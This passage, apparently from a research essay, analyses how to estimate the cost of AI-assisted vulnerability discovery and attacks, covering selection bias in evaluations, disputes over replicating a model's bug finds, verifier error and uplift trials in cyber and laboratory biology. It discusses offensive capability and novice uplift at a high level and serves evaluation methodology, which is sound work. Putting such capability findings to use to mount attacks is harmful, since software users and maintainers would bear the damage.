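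Evaluators sometimes choose targets because they are hard instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety document published with that model, describes a test of 63 capture-the-flag challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. OpenAI had a good reason to choose hard challenges, because its models were solving nearly all of the older ones. But selecting them this way makes the earlier model look worse than it was, since some challenges will be on the list only because that model was unlucky. Suppose a model solves each of many challenges half the time and makes four runs at each. It will fail all four runs on about 6% of them. An evaluator who kept only those challenges would record a success rate of zero, although new runs would succeed half the time. A comparison of costs on such a list would exaggerate how much the cost of success had fallen.

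### The dispute over AISLE's replication

The choice of target also matters in a dispute over whether cheap models can reproduce Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries. The security company AISLE published the best-known attempt in April 2026. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes showing small models the code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models tested recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, but only one of eight fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. The prompts often included a hint about what to consider. Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, not in the model.

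Critics replied that AISLE had skipped the expensive part, which is searching for the flaw. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, compared AISLE's test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues that discovering a flaw is orders of magnitude harder than verifying one. Fort had already acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full search, but argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search until the model saw the right code.

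In Semgrep's test, five models each had eight runs and no hints, and none fully identified the OpenBSD flaw from the whole file. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. When it received only that function, it did so in all eight. Providing the function therefore made success about four times as likely, and narrowing a file to the right function is only the last step of a search that starts with tens of thousands of files.

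*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the models mostly failed even when Semgrep showed them the right function, but this is true only under strict marking. When shown the OpenBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 explained the flaw fully in one of eight runs and identified two of its three parts in the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time.

Another weakness of AISLE's test was that all the code in it was flawed, so a model that called every function vulnerable would have got a perfect score. After a reader raised this problem, Fort showed the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Of the six models tested three times each, only one recognised the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time.

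In *System Over Model*, Fort then answered the main objection with a full search. AISLE built a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, without indicating which files matter, and has the model recheck its own findings. Fort ran it on the whole FreeBSD core, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan found previously unknown bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. Model use for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests of the scanner cost under $100 in total.

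Fort tested the scanner separately on Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, using only the file that contained it. GPT-5.4 nano found the flaw in two of three runs. The scanner treats each file independently, so it should find the flaw at the same rate in a full scan. Someone who repeated the full scan until it found the flaw would then need 1.5 scans on average, at a cost of under $150. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that the model fees for finding this flaw are low even when the search is included.

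The result doesn't extend to the OpenBSD flaw, which Fort does not claim to have rediscovered in this way. Fort also says the新 approach is more than a hundred times cheaper than Anthropic's, based on a cost to Anthropic of tens of thousands of dollars. Carlini and colleagues gave a cost of that size for OpenBSD but none for FreeBSD. Their model also turned the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack, which AISLE's scanner doesn't attempt.

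A single run can be misleading. *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent rerun by clearbluejar, used AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and neither reported the known flaw the first time. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the flawed file, Gemma 4 31B found the flaw in all 17 runs. The other model had spotted the flaw at first but rejected it when rechecking. When clearbluejar repeated that check 14 times, the model kept the finding 11 times.

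Only someone who knew where the flaw was would have chosen that file for a second look. A real searcher would have had to rescan all 50 files. That would have been cheap, since the whole project cost about $12, but it would have produced more false alarms. Gemma's first scan passed 30 findings as valid. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw clearbluejar was looking for.

The tests in this dispute differ mainly in how much of the search they include:

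| Test | What the model received | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fort's first test | The flawed code, often with a hint | Recognising a flaw that someone else has located |
| Semgrep's function test | The flawed function, without a hint | The same, with less help |
| Semgrep's file test | The right file | Finding a flaw within one file |
| clearbluejar's first scans | About 50 files | Finding a known flaw in a chosen part of the system, and the false alarms |
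| Fort's full scan | About 35,000 files | Finding new flaws, before anyone reviews the results |

AISLE has since based its case on discoveries in widely used software. Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's full product matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. The April 2026 release of the encryption library OpenSSL credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one of the same five. By late August, AISLE had found six of the ten flaws awaiting publication in the data-transfer tool curl, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reported none.

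Nobody told AISLE's system where these flaws were, so they are much better evidence of its ability to search than the first test was. But AISLE doesn't report how many runs it took to find them or how much it spent, so the cost per flaw can't be calculated. The choice of software also affects who looks better. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security bugs that Firefox fixed in April 2026. AISLE, Semgrep and Anthropic all sell products and could benefit commercially from winning this argument.

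### Choosing the best scaffold

The same model can perform very differently in different set-ups. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs by another company, Vidoc. In Semgrep's whole-file test, the same model missed it in all eight runs. If the two set-ups had the same success rate, there would be less than a 1% chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs, though the companies may have marked the answers differently. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that matching the scaffold well to the model could change results in simulated attack-and-defence contests by up to a factor of 2.6.

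Evaluators therefore have good reason to try several scaffolds, but reporting the best result introduces a bias. Suppose an evaluator gives ten scaffolds 20 runs each, and every scaffold has a true success rate of 5%. Through luck alone, the best of the ten will show a success rate of about 13% on average. If a run costs $10, the true expected cost per success is $200, but an estimate based on the 13% rate would be about $75.

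More runs reduce the bias, so with 200 runs per scaffold the best would show a success rate of about 7.5%. Twenty runs are also too few to identify a scaffold that really is better. If nine scaffolds succeed 5% of the time and the tenth 15%, the tenth will have more successes than any other in only about 46% of comparisons. In roughly another third, at least one of the worse scaffolds will have more successes than the tenth.

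Irregular gives "best-harness" success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges involving real phones, databases and other systems. These are the rates of whichever scaffold, or harness, did best. The model solved 19 of the 197 challenges at least once. Irregular doesn't state how many scaffolds it compared or how many runs each made, so readers can't estimate the size of the bias.

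The suite's design prevents some other kinds of selection. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that discoveries made in the wild depend on the choice of system, the operator's set-up and luck. In FrontierCyber, the evaluators predict how hard each challenge will be before any run. They also fix the system, the goal and the model's starting position in advance, so they can't choose a goal afterwards to match what the model achieved.

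A good argument for best-harness rates is that a determined attacker would also try several scaffolds and keep the best one. An average that included nine poor scaffolds would understate what such an attacker could do. The bias arises only because evaluators use the same runs to choose the scaffold and to measure it. An evaluator can remove it by choosing a scaffold first and then calculating its success rate only from fresh runs. In the example with ten equal scaffolds, the success rate in the fresh runs would average 5%. On real systems, the evaluator should make these runs before the flaws become public or are fixed, because either would change the difficulty.

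Attackers must also pay to compare scaffolds. In the same example, testing ten scaffolds costs $2,000, ten times the expected cost of one success. An attacker who plans to hit hundreds of similar targets can spread this cost over all of them, but one with a single target might do better to pick a reasonable scaffold and keep trying.

The same bias can affect a scaffold that someone improves in stages. After reading all 30 of Gemma's findings, clearbluejar added a step to assess whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This step cut the list to five findings and kept the known flaw in all five separate tests. It also cut the other model's list from 21 to four. These results are promising, but both lists came from the same 50 files, so a scan of different code would be a fairer test.

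Some scores combine the best parts of several runs. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs website code, evaluators check for 16 abilities an attacker might gain from each flaw. OpenAI made five runs per flaw and counted an ability if any of the five demonstrated it. If one run showed half the abilities and another showed the rest, the model would get full marks even if no single run completed the attack. Such a score shows which parts of an attack the model can carry out, but any cost reported with it should cover all five runs.

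### Published showcases

Evaluators can also use hindsight when they choose which successes to describe. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to turn each into an attack that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded. The researchers wrote up the two successes they believed best demonstrated the model's abilities. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day. The other, which was more difficult because it combined several flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

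These prices cover the model's work on one successful exploit, at the rates Anthropic charges developers. They exclude failed attempts, other people's earlier discovery of the flaws, and the several days Anthropic's researchers spent checking and writing up the two exploits. They also don't apply to every Linux machine, because both exploits require a permission that most well-protected machines don't grant.

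Both figures are therefore hindsight costs, but expected cost is probably much closer to hindsight cost here than it was for OpenBSD, because the success rate was high. "More than half" of 40 means at least 21 successes and at most 19 failures, or at most about 0.9 failures per success. If failed and successful attempts cost the same, the expected cost per success is at most 1.9 times the hindsight cost, or under $3,800 for the more expensive exploit. If each failure cost nearly six times as much as a success, as in Irregular's network challenge, that limit would rise to about $12,500.

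These estimates treat the $2,000 exploit as typical, and it probably wasn't. Researchers who want to show what a model can do tend to choose difficult examples, which usually cost more. The average success may have been cheaper, in which case choosing this example made the capability look more expensive than it was.

Disclosure rules also affect which examples appear. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired when Anthropic published its account, so the researchers could not describe them in detail. They write that they could discuss only the simplest of the exploits for newly discovered flaws.

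The Linux showcase could also mislead readers about what the model can do to a machine it has no access to. Both exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. In several thousand other runs on Linux, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues report this failure but not what the runs cost. At $10 to $20 each, similar to the OpenBSD search, the runs would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

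A fixed collection of targets avoids many of these problems. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each. Mythos Preview gained complete control over what a program does next, the most serious result, on ten separate targets, or about once every 700 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, which suggests with 95% confidence that its success rate was below about one in 2,300. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of these runs, but if each cost $10, Mythos Preview's expected cost per success would be about $7,000.

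## The cost of checking results and other work outside the model bill

A model bill covers only the runs. Before the first run, someone has to build the scaffold and prepare test machines. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the successes the model reports are real. Including this work gives:

cost per real success = (cost of runs + cost of reviewing every reported success + set-up cost) ÷ number of real successes

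Suppose 100 runs at $1 each produce two real findings and 28 false ones, and each report costs $100 to review. The runs cost $100 and reviewing all 30 reports costs $3,000. Each real finding therefore costs $1,550 before set-up costs, compared with $50 if only the model bill is counted.

The review cost per real finding is the price of one review divided by the share of reports that are real. Here 1 in 15 reports is real, so reviews add $1,500 to the cost of each finding. Cutting the price of a run by 90% would reduce the total cost per finding only from $1,550 to $1,505. A free filter that removed 90% of the false reports and kept both real ones would reduce it to $290.

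The cost of review matters less when runs are expensive and produce few findings. If Anthropic's $20,000 OpenBSD campaign produced fifty findings, each review would have to cost $400 to double the total cost.

### Heelan's experiment with o3

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives unusually complete counts of true and false reports. Heelan, a security researcher, had found a flaw by hand in the part of Linux that shares files over a network, and tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. Heelan used no scaffold and gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code with an instruction to look for one type of flaw.

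In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw eight times, reported no flaw 66 times and made 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so at least one count is slightly off or some runs fell into two groups.) A reviewer would therefore have 36 reports to check, or 4.5 for each true one. But all eight true reports described the same flaw, so the reviewer could stop at the first true one. Checking the reports in random order, they would reach it after about four reviews on average.

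Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, again in 100 runs. It found the known flaw once, and another run reported a flaw that was new to Heelan. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. That matches two useful reports in 100 runs, so Heelan may have counted runs that reported nothing as noise.

Heelan doesn't give the cost in dollars. The prompts came to about 27,000 tokens per run in the smaller test and 100,000 in the larger one. At $10 per million tokens, for example, the prompts would have cost $27 in total for the smaller test and $100 for the larger one, before the charge for the model's answers. If all 100 runs in the larger test had produced reports, reviewing them at $100 each would have cost $10,000.

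False reports can also make a reviewer miss something useful. Some of o3's reports included the reason an obvious repair for the known flaw would not fully work. Heelan had overlooked this when proposing that repair. With so many false reports to check, Heelan could not be sure of reading each one carefully enough to notice it. In a reply to a reader, Heelan says that it doesn't matter if a model produces 99% nonsense as long as some mechanism can filter it out. This is true if the filter is accurate and takes little work to use.

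### Automatic checks and human judgment

For memory errors, the crash detector is such a filter. All 112 bugs it reported in Firefox were genuine, but Anthropic acknowledges that some had no bearing on security. Anthropic counts 22 vulnerabilities among its findings, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. If only vulnerabilities count as successes, about a fifth of the 112 reports succeeded.

Human checking was much slower than the search. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the first Firefox flaw by hand, and by the time they had reported it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each report. This saved Anthropic time but left more of the checking to Mozilla.

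Logic errors have no equivalent of the crash detector. A login page that lets someone in without a password may run smoothly, and only a person or model that understands what the page is for can tell that something is wrong. Carlini and colleagues say their near-perfect check does not work for such flaws.

Reviewers must also judge how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

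A later and larger review was less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave partners early access to Mythos Preview, covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The two reviews measured slightly different things, but reviewers in the later one rated 31% of the real flaws below "high". Relying on the model's own ratings would therefore underestimate the cost per serious flaw by more than a third.

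According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), Claude models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace.

The 94.2% may not hold for the other candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most severe. It is also a generous measure of success because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that the software's developers don't intend to fix. Some of the dashboard's totals fell in November after Anthropic found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. A duplicate can cost as much to review as a new flaw, but it adds nothing to the number of successes.

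Even so, a much higher share of these reports are real than of o3's in 2025. When 94.2% are real, a $100 review adds about $106 to the cost of each real finding, compared with $450 at the rate in Heelan's smaller test. Better models can't reduce the added cost below the price of one review unless they also make human review quicker or unnecessary, so review will probably account for a growing share of the total as runs get cheaper.

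### What Mozilla's engineers did

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the company's early audits with models such as GPT-4, which produced too many false reports to be practical on a large scale. The later scaffold worked much better because the model could write and run a test for each suspected flaw and drop the ones it couldn't reproduce.

Engineers built this scaffold on top of systems that Mozilla already used to test Firefox with random inputs. They first watched the model work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many copies on temporary virtual machines, each searching a particular file. They also had to build a process for choosing where to search, removing duplicates, tracking and ranking the findings, and releasing fixes. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested fixes and managed releases.

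Mozilla doesn't give a cost for any of this. Hacktron, a security company, guesses that Mozilla used at least $100,000 worth of tokens to find the 271 flaws it credited to Mythos Preview, or about $370 per flaw. If 100 engineers had each spent just one week on the project, at $2,500 a week, their time would have cost $250,000. Much of the engineers' work went into repairs, though, which an attacker would not need to make.

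Mozilla saves some review time by not building exploits. It rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high-severity, but it bases such ratings on the type of crash and assumes that an attacker with enough time might be able to exploit them. This is sensible for a developer who plans to fix every flaw anyway, but it means that dividing Mozilla's spending by 180 would not give the cost of a working attack.

The finder's accounts don't include the work that its reports create for developers, and those without Mozilla's resources can struggle to keep up with the reports. Some maintainers of free software asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which a curl maintainer describes "an avalanche of high priority work".

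### Why retries gain less when the verifier errs

A searcher who can't review every report may simply use the first result that the verifier accepts. Let a be the probability that a run produces a real success and the verifier accepts it, and let b be the probability that a run produces a false success and the verifier accepts that. If runs are independent, the chance of ending up with a real success after at most k runs is:

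a ÷ (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^k]

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this formula. The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The searcher's chance of a real success therefore never exceeds a ÷ (a + b), the share of accepted results that are real.

With the rates from the example of two real and 28 false findings in 100 runs, a is 0.02 and b is 0.28:

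| Maximum runs | Chance that at least one run really succeeds | Chance that the first accepted result is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 6.7% |

Pass@k keeps rising with more runs, but after ten runs the searcher gains almost nothing more from retrying. To do better, the searcher must pay for a more accurate check. Someone attacking a live system could test each result on the target, at the risk of alerting the defenders.

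Verifiers can also reject real successes. If a verifier rejects half of them, a searcher needs twice as many runs, on average, to get one accepted. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software faults with a single attempt at each. Adding an AI check lowered this to 25.1% because the check rejected some correct repairs.

More retries can make the problem worse when tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs for the problems OpenAI had used to test Codex. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much more thorough tests to find the false successes. Later attempts went mostly to the hard problems, where false successes were more common.

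Stroebl and colleagues then counted a false success as a loss. When a false success did four times as much harm as a real success did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though attempts were free. Some weak models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

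These models are old, but Iyengar's newer analysis supports the main point with other tasks and verifiers. On a set of mathematics problems, at least one of a small model's many attempts was right for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. Adding more AI judges didn't necessarily help, because they made the same mistakes. On another mathematics test, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points there, but by up to 4.8 points on a science test where the judges' errors overlapped less.

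Iyengar also found that wrong programs were harder to detect when better models wrote them. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more likely to be right than Vicuna-7B's, because GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong ones. If security reports follow the same pattern, people who review reports from stronger models will see fewer false ones but may need longer to reject each one.

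### Set-up, labour and the price of the model

Human guidance can replace some of the runs. Hacktron describes a research session that used about $200 in tokens and one to two days of a professional researcher's time. If the researcher cost $1,000 a day, tokens would make up only 9% to 17% of the total. Hacktron argues that without a skilled operator, the model bill would reach thousands of dollars even for a fairly small project. The company has a commercial interest in the value of human expertise, but its general point is sound because choosing well where to look raises the success rate of each run. A report that prices only the tokens from a guided session leaves out the cost of the expert work that contributed to the result.

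Some costs cover work that can serve many targets. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Linux flaws that may still affect Android, spent $1,164 on screening known flaws and checking which targets to test, or about $65 for each of the 18 targets on which the researchers reproduced flaws. Reviewing 10,000 flaws separately for every target, at $0.93 per review, would have cost more than $9,200 per target.

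A scaffold can also be reused, so one that costs $20,000 to build adds only $200 to each of a hundred successes. Mozilla found it easy to substitute a newer model once its system was in place. It says that a scaffold may work for other projects, although the process around it has to suit each one. Later searchers may not need to build their own, since Anthropic offers its scaffold to qualifying security teams and Cisco has published the specification for a similar system.

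| Cost | Would an attacker pay it? | Can many targets share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | Yes | Mostly not, except for general screening |
| Reviewing reports | Yes, until one proves usable | No, unless the targets share the same code |
| Building a scaffold | Yes, unless a suitable one is available | Yes |
| Test machines | Yes, to test an attack privately | Partly, if the machines can be reused |
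| Human guidance | Yes, unless the model can work alone | Partly, since skills carry over but study of one program may not |
| Reporting and repairing flaws | No | Not relevant to an attacker |

An attacker's review bill could be higher or lower than a defender's. The attacker can stop at the first usable flaw, but can't ask the software's developers for help, as a defender can. Anthropic, for example, has sent maintainers 3,225 findings without independent review, leaving the maintainers to identify any false ones.

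The cost of a run also depends on who is paying. The $4,000 for Anthropic's Firefox exploit experiment was the price in credits for its API, the service through which developers pay to use its models. Anthropic's own computing costs may have been lower, since an API price can include a profit and a share of other expenses. The API price is the better estimate of an attacker's costs if the attacker can buy access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately pays for hardware and electricity instead, and the cost of each run depends on how fully they use the machines.

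## Comparing cost with and without AI in uplift studies

To measure how much AI adds to an attack, we need the expected cost of the same task with and without AI. Even the full cost with AI isn't enough, because people can carry out some attacks without it. If a success costs $1,000 with AI and $1,200 without, AI has hardly changed the danger. But if it costs $100,000 without AI, AI has made the attack affordable to many more people.

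An uplift study can supply both figures. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such studies as measuring how access to AI affects human performance, through randomised controlled trials or similar methods. In a typical trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated. Everyone attempts the same task under the same time limit, and the researchers compare how many people complete it, how long they take and how good the results are. The expected cost per success in each group is the pay of everyone in it plus any model fees, divided by the number of completions.

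### Timing only the people who finish

Hindsight enters when researchers time only the people who finish, since nobody knew beforehand who they would be. Imagine a trial with 50 people in each group and a limit of 40 hours:

| | With AI | Without AI | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 5 | 2 | 2.5-fold |
| Average time of those who finish | 20 hours | 25 hours | 1.25-fold |
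| Hours spent by the whole group | 1,900 | 1,970 | – |
| Hours per completion | 380 | 985 | 2.6-fold |

The five finishers with AI spent 100 hours between them, and the other 45 people spent 1,800 hours and failed. Most of the benefit of AI here is that more people finish, which the finishers' times can't show. (With so few completions, the benefit could also be luck. If AI made no difference, a split of seven completions at least this favourable to AI would still occur about 22% of the time.)

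The finishers' times can even make AI seem to slow people down when it helps them. Suppose AI lets two strong participants finish in 15 hours each and eight weaker ones in 35. The finishers with AI then average 31 hours, against 25 without it. But the group with AI works only 191 hours per completion, about a fifth of the 985 hours without it.

The distortion is smaller when nearly everyone finishes. *SkillLens* (2026) tested a tool for diagnosing faults in the skills that AI agents use. Nine of the ten people in each group finished, and their median times were 26 minutes with the tool and 32 without. Including the person who failed in each group would move each median only from the fifth-fastest time to halfway between the fifth and sixth.

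### Unfinished attempts as censored data

Someone who gives up after 40 hours might have finished in hour 41 or never. Statisticians call this observation *right-censored*, because we know only that the time needed is longer than 40 hours. Leaving it out or recording it as a success at 40 hours makes the task look quicker than it is.

The *Kaplan–Meier method* uses these partial observations to estimate what share of people would have finished by each point. Each time someone finishes, it multiplies the estimated unfinished share by the fraction of people still working just before then who did not finish. Suppose that ten people start, one finishes at hour 5, two leave at hour 10, and one of the remaining seven finishes at hour 20. The unfinished share falls to 90% and then to 90% × 6/7, or 77%. An estimated 23% would therefore have finished by hour 20, slightly more than the 20% who did.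 This assumes that the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because they were stuck. The *log-rank test* checks whether two groups' estimates over time differ by more than chance would explain.

Researchers can also calculate the *restricted mean time*, which is the average time people spend before they finish or reach the limit. This is the average of min(T, t) in the formula for run limits, and dividing it by the share of people who finish gives the hours per completion. In the example, the restricted mean is 38 hours with AI and 39.4 without. The difference is less than 4% because nearly everyone in both groups reaches the limit.

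So the same data show either a 4% gain or a 2.6-fold gain. The 4% figure is right for one person who will give up after 40 hours and wants to know how much time AI will save. An organisation that needs a success should use the 2.6-fold figure if it can replace each person who fails with a similar one, which is easier to do with runs of a model than with people.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

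Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that used harmless substitutes and together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could retry each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

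The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, and only nine people managed it: four with AI and five without.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
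| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. (Some of the percentages are calculated from the paper's ratios and differences.) The difference in cell growing came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%).

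Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 148 hours. If attendance was the same in both groups, the AI group spent about 2,850 hours per completion of the central tasks, and the group without AI spent about 2,250. One more completion in the AI group would have closed nearly all of that gap, so the gap is not evidence that AI made people slower.

The trial does make a very large benefit unlikely. Hong and colleagues designed it to detect a rise in completions from 18.8% to 40.4%, or about 22 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. But when success is this rare, a difference of a few points can greatly change the labour needed per success. If AI raised the success rate 2.6-fold, the upper end of the interval, that labour would fall by about 62%. At the lower end, it would roughly quadruple. Hong and colleagues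 calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their time data show more of a benefit, at least for growing cells. With unfinished attempts treated as censored, the restricted mean was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, and the 95% interval for the time saved was one to eleven days. These are calendar days, and participants worked on several tasks at once, so they don't directly measure labour. The published figures imply that people who succeeded took about 24 days with AI and 28 without, a 1.15-fold gain, but this comparison ignores dropouts. Days per completion give a gain of about 1.5-fold. For the central tasks together, the restricted means were 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without, out of a possible 53, but this measure can hardly detect a difference when about 94% of people never finish.

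After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. This progress is a reason to suspect a real benefit, but converting it into a cost per success requires knowing how many of those people would eventually have finished. The same limitation applies to *Script Kiddie Uplift*, in which novices who received AI-written code for cyberattacks progressed nearly one step further on average.

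The models in the trial are now well out of date. Participants mostly used Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI models such as o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that had a researcher on the trial, calls the result a "mid-2025 snapshot". Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a more specific reason to expect better results from newer models. They examined what participants asked the models and what the participants then did in the DNA task. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several DNA fragments, and 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt. Four others used an unsuitable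 method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the models' bad advice caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with AI today.

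Results from computer-based tests may not carry over to a laboratory either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier uplift studies, including one in which AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate at biology tasks on a computer. The gain was in the quality of answers, and Hong and colleagues found no comparable gain in physical work.

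### RAND's novices and RAND's agents

The research organisation RAND has published two easily confused studies of cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences in completion were not significant.

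On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The effect on cost depends on how many would have succeeded without AI. A rise from 18% to 36% would halve the number of attempts per success, but a rise from 72% to 90% would reduce it by only a fifth.

Aguirre and colleagues also report that, among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. This figure leaves out the time spent by novices who didn't finish, so if AI also helped more novices to finish, the total time per completion may have fallen by more than 2.2-fold. But the groups who finished with and without AI contain different kinds of people, so the figure doesn't show how much faster AI would make any particular novice.

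RAND followed this trial in June 2026 with *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). RAND researchers, rather than novices, gave the challenges from the earlier trial to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models carry out tasks on a computer, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their simple prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only to deal with stalled processes. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

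There was no new comparison group, so agents in 2026 were compared with people who had used chatbots, or no AI, months earlier. This would be a serious weakness if the gap in results were small, but people almost always failed and the agents solved everything. A modest difference between the groups couldn't explain that gap. The result is strong evidence that these challenges no longer require much skill.

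The cost is less certain. RAND's summary doesn't state how many attempts the agents made or whether the $20 includes failed ones. If it covers only the successful attempts, it is a hindsight cost. The researchers also saw one model use progress that another model had left on a target, which saved time and money. A model attacking a fresh target would have had to do that work itself. The operators also knew the challenges already, so they may have been better than a novice at telling a stalled process from a slow one. A trial that randomly assigned novices to work with or without agents would show how much these factors matter.

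### A trial with a fixed amount of time

The newest trial avoids the problem of unfinished attempts by giving everyone the same amount of time and counting what they achieve. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It matched participants in pairs by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person had eight hours and a separate copy of the same simulated network.

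Each group therefore spent 160 hours in total, and the labour per result is easy to calculate from the published averages:

| Hours of work per result | With AI | Without AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid finding | 0.52 | 1.43 | 2.7-fold |
| A finding of high or critical severity | 0.85 | 1.95 | 2.3-fold |
| A tester who got into the internal network | 12.3 | 53.3 | 4.3-fold |

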